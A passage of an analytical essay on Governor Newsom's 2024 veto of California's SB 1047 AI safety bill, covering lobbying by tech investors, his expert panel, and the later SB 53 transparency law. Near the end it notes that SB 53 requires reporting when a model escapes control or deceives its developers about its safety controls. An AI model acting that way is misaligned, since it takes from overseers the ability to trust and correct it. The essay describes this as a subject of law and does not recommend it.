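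| No mention | The shutdown duty would end open-source AI | Absent, though he raised open source on 17 September |
| No mention | China would take the lead | Absent |
| No mention | The backers are doomers or effective altruists | Absent |

Newsom therefore shared the campaign's most respectable arguments and left out its least accurate ones. The argument in the evidence row counts as only partly shared because Midha used the lack of evidence to dismiss the danger, while Newsom used it to ask for a better-informed law. Newsom contradicted the campaign outright on the size of the models, which seemed odd and led many of the bill's supporters to doubt that he meant it.

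### Whether the stated reasons were a pretext

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the constituency for Newsom's first objection, that SB 1047 was too lenient on small models, was "zero". Opponents had feared that the bill would reach small developers, and supporters had gladly promised that it would not. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely asked whether the danger of both large and small models was supposed to be a reason to regulate neither. Writing in The Guardian, Lovely attributed the veto to the AI industry's fierce resistance.

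Newsom's allies also seemed to miss his reasoning. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, dominate, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). She was praising him for sparing small developers, whom he had said the bill should not overlook.

Michael Cohen, a critic TheZvi quotes, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. Whether Newsom sought changes is a good test of his sincerity. When he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks that same weekend, he said he had offered several amendments, which the bill's backers had not accepted. His message on SB 1047 mentions no such offer.

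One of Alexander's sources read Newsom more charitably, and thought he meant that the state should regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying models. If OpenAI trained a model and another company adapted it for legal work, the second company would then bear most of the responsibility for safety. Dean Ball disliked the idea of regulating every use but accepted that Newsom really did intend to regulate AI further. Like Newsom, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI preferred rules for how AI is used.

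The bills that Newsom signed that month give this reading some support, because many of them regulated uses of AI. One required health care providers to tell patients when generative AI had written messages about their treatment, and another limited how health insurers could use AI in their decisions. A third, AB 2013, weakens Alexander's claim that nobody wanted to regulate small developers. It required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish details of their training data, and its exemptions, which covered security, aircraft and defence, did not depend on the developer's size. This is a much lighter duty than testing models for weapons risks, but it shows that Newsom was willing to put some duties on small firms.

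Newsom may have sincerely preferred to regulate uses, but Alexander and TheZvi argued that a law on uses binds only users who obey the law. If a terrorist group adapts a downloaded model to design a pathogen, California cannot expect the group to file a risk assessment. Rules for hospitals and insurers can work because those organizations have addresses, licences and lawyers. Newsom did not answer this objection in his veto message.

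### The lobbying of the governor

Critics who call the reasons a pretext usually point to the people close to Newsom. The best documented link to a16z is Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom the firm hired as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. In 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* described how Kinney advised the governor while companies paid his firm to influence the governor and his staff. Newsom's attendance at Kinney's birthday dinner during the pandemic helped provoke the campaign to remove him from office in 2021.

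Ron Conway, a technology investor, helped Newsom survive the recall campaign. Astral Codex Ten reports that he organised technology companies against the recall and gave $200,000 of his own money. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), a Politico article, names him among the wealthy investors who fought SB 1047 and notes that he had previously supported both Newsom and Wiener. Transformer adds that he "reportedly lobbied hard" and owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Those stakes don't clearly explain his opposition, since OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic leaned towards it. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much.

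There is less evidence about the other two men. Alexander lists Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, and Garry Tan as influential opponents, and guesses that "something vaguely similar" to Conway's influence "probably" applied to them. White and Korte report only that Hoffman praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto, which does not show that he lobbied for it. Tan opposed the bill in public, but there is no public account of anything he said to the governor in private.

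Many others also had access to Newsom. Lofgren wrote to him, and Pelosi was close to him. Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. In August 2024, the month the Assembly passed the bill, Newsom and Nvidia's chief executive signed an agreement to train students and workers in AI, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state officials in the first half of the year, though the Los Angeles Times notes that this lobbying also covered dozens of other policies. The bill's supporters had access too. Shortly before his conversation with Benioff, Newsom listened backstage as two leaders in the AI field argued over whether he should sign the bill.

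CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047* says that observers considered the lobbying, along with opposition from Congress, a key factor in the veto. They may well be right, but knowing that Conway or Kinney spoke to the governor does not show which argument worked. Conway could have warned him about open-source developers, lost tax revenue, the next election or a doomsday cult, and the public would have seen the same veto. Newsom joked that the decision on a bill like this one depends on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was.

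Newsom might have vetoed the bill even without these calls. He had warned against overregulation in May, and he had vetoed a driverless truck bill in 2023. California's budget also depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was "actually quite risk-averse" and unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition. Catie Stewart, a former aide to Wiener, suggested that someone considering a run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors.

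Newsom sometimes defied the tech industry. In 2024 he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children over the opposition of two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, told White and Korte that the governor rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

### What he did next

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to help the state develop "guardrails" for AI, and told state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophes. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, would lead the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Teri Olle, whose organisation had sponsored the bill, thought it "ironic" to give this work to such an outspoken opponent of the bill, and doubted that anything meaningful would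 result. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI.

Olle's doubts proved too pessimistic. The Office of the Governor of California released the group's draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report also found that evidence had grown since the draft both for loss of control and for AI's potential to help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The later randomised trial of novices gives less support to the weapons finding, at least for biology. A group that one of SB 1047's best-known opponents helped to lead had thus treated loss of control as a subject for evidence, less than a year after her side's allies were calling such fears science fiction.

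Wiener used the group's recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The differences between the two bills are a better guide to what Newsom would accept than anything he said in 2024.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Write it, follow it and publish a copy | Publish it, along with evaluations of risk |
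| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Harm caused by a model | Attorney General could seek damages | No new liability |

SB 53 was mostly a transparency law, but it kept CalCompute and the whistleblower protection from SB 1047. It also let the Attorney General seek civil penalties from companies that broke its rules. In the weeks after the veto, Ball had suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and predicted that any one of them would lead to something sensible. SB 53 included the whistleblower protection and transparency pieces.

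SB 53's disclosure rules applied to the largest AI companies, although the bill should have covered small models if Newsom's first objection had been decisive. It also regulated developers regardless of where people used their models, which he had criticized in his third objection. His objection about evidence is more consistent with his later actions, because he asked for an expert study and then signed a bill based on one. But SB 53 dropped the ban on release, the shutdown duty, the audits and the liability, and the industry had complained about all of these far more than Newsom had. The burden on large developers therefore probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests, although he could also have changed his mind about the threshold after reading the report.

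SB 53 is also strong evidence that Newsom did not think only a cult would fear losing control of AI. It requires companies to report serious incidents, including loss of control of a model and cases where a model deceives its developers about how well its safety controls are working, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Ball had counted the idea of an AI hiding its behaviour from its makers among those of the "doomer echo chamber". The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm did not sponsor SB 53, which may have made the bill easier to support, but two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security Action California, did, along with the Secure AI Project.

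The two investment firms that led the 2024 campaign were much less prominent in the debate over SB 53. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, cites a blog post in which a16z questioned whether some of California's AI bills were compatible with the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. The firm had made the same objection to SB 1047. Y Combinator does not appear to have published its own position on SB 53.

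Both firms did fight another Californian bill that year. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reported that they ran advertisements through a new coalition, the American Innovators Network, against AB 1064, a bill on chatbots that act as companions to children. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reported that Newsom rejected the bill after the industry fought it. This counts somewhat against the charitable reading of his 2024 veto, because AB 1064 regulated a particular use whose danger is fairly well documented. It also counts against a16z's old argument that the state should regulate what people do with models, not the models themselves, though critics of AB 1064 complained specifically that its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad.

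### What the campaigners said afterwards

The bill's opponents mostly celebrated at first. Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute", Roll Call reported, and some technologists in San Francisco held a "SB 1047 Veto Party". Conway promised to work with Newsom on a "responsible and safe AI regulatory framework". *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter published by Andrew Ng's education company, praised Newsom's insistence on evidence and thanked Casado, LeCun and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, for helping to defeat the bill. Ball was the only prominent critic to publicly revise his view of the bill's backers. Andreessen is not known to have withdrawn the word "cult" or said whether he had meant it to cover SB 1047's sponsors.

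Casado discussed his part in the campaign at a conference in December 2024. He said that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased, and that he "should be a voice" but "should not drive the conversation". On SB 1047, he admitted, "I was actually driving the conversation." He hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers in future. Brice reports that he still called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills then before American legislatures, because it made developers liable. He conceded that such liability was "maybe" worth having for AI, but objected that it would depart from 30 to 40 years of software policy. Brice's report does not mention doomers.
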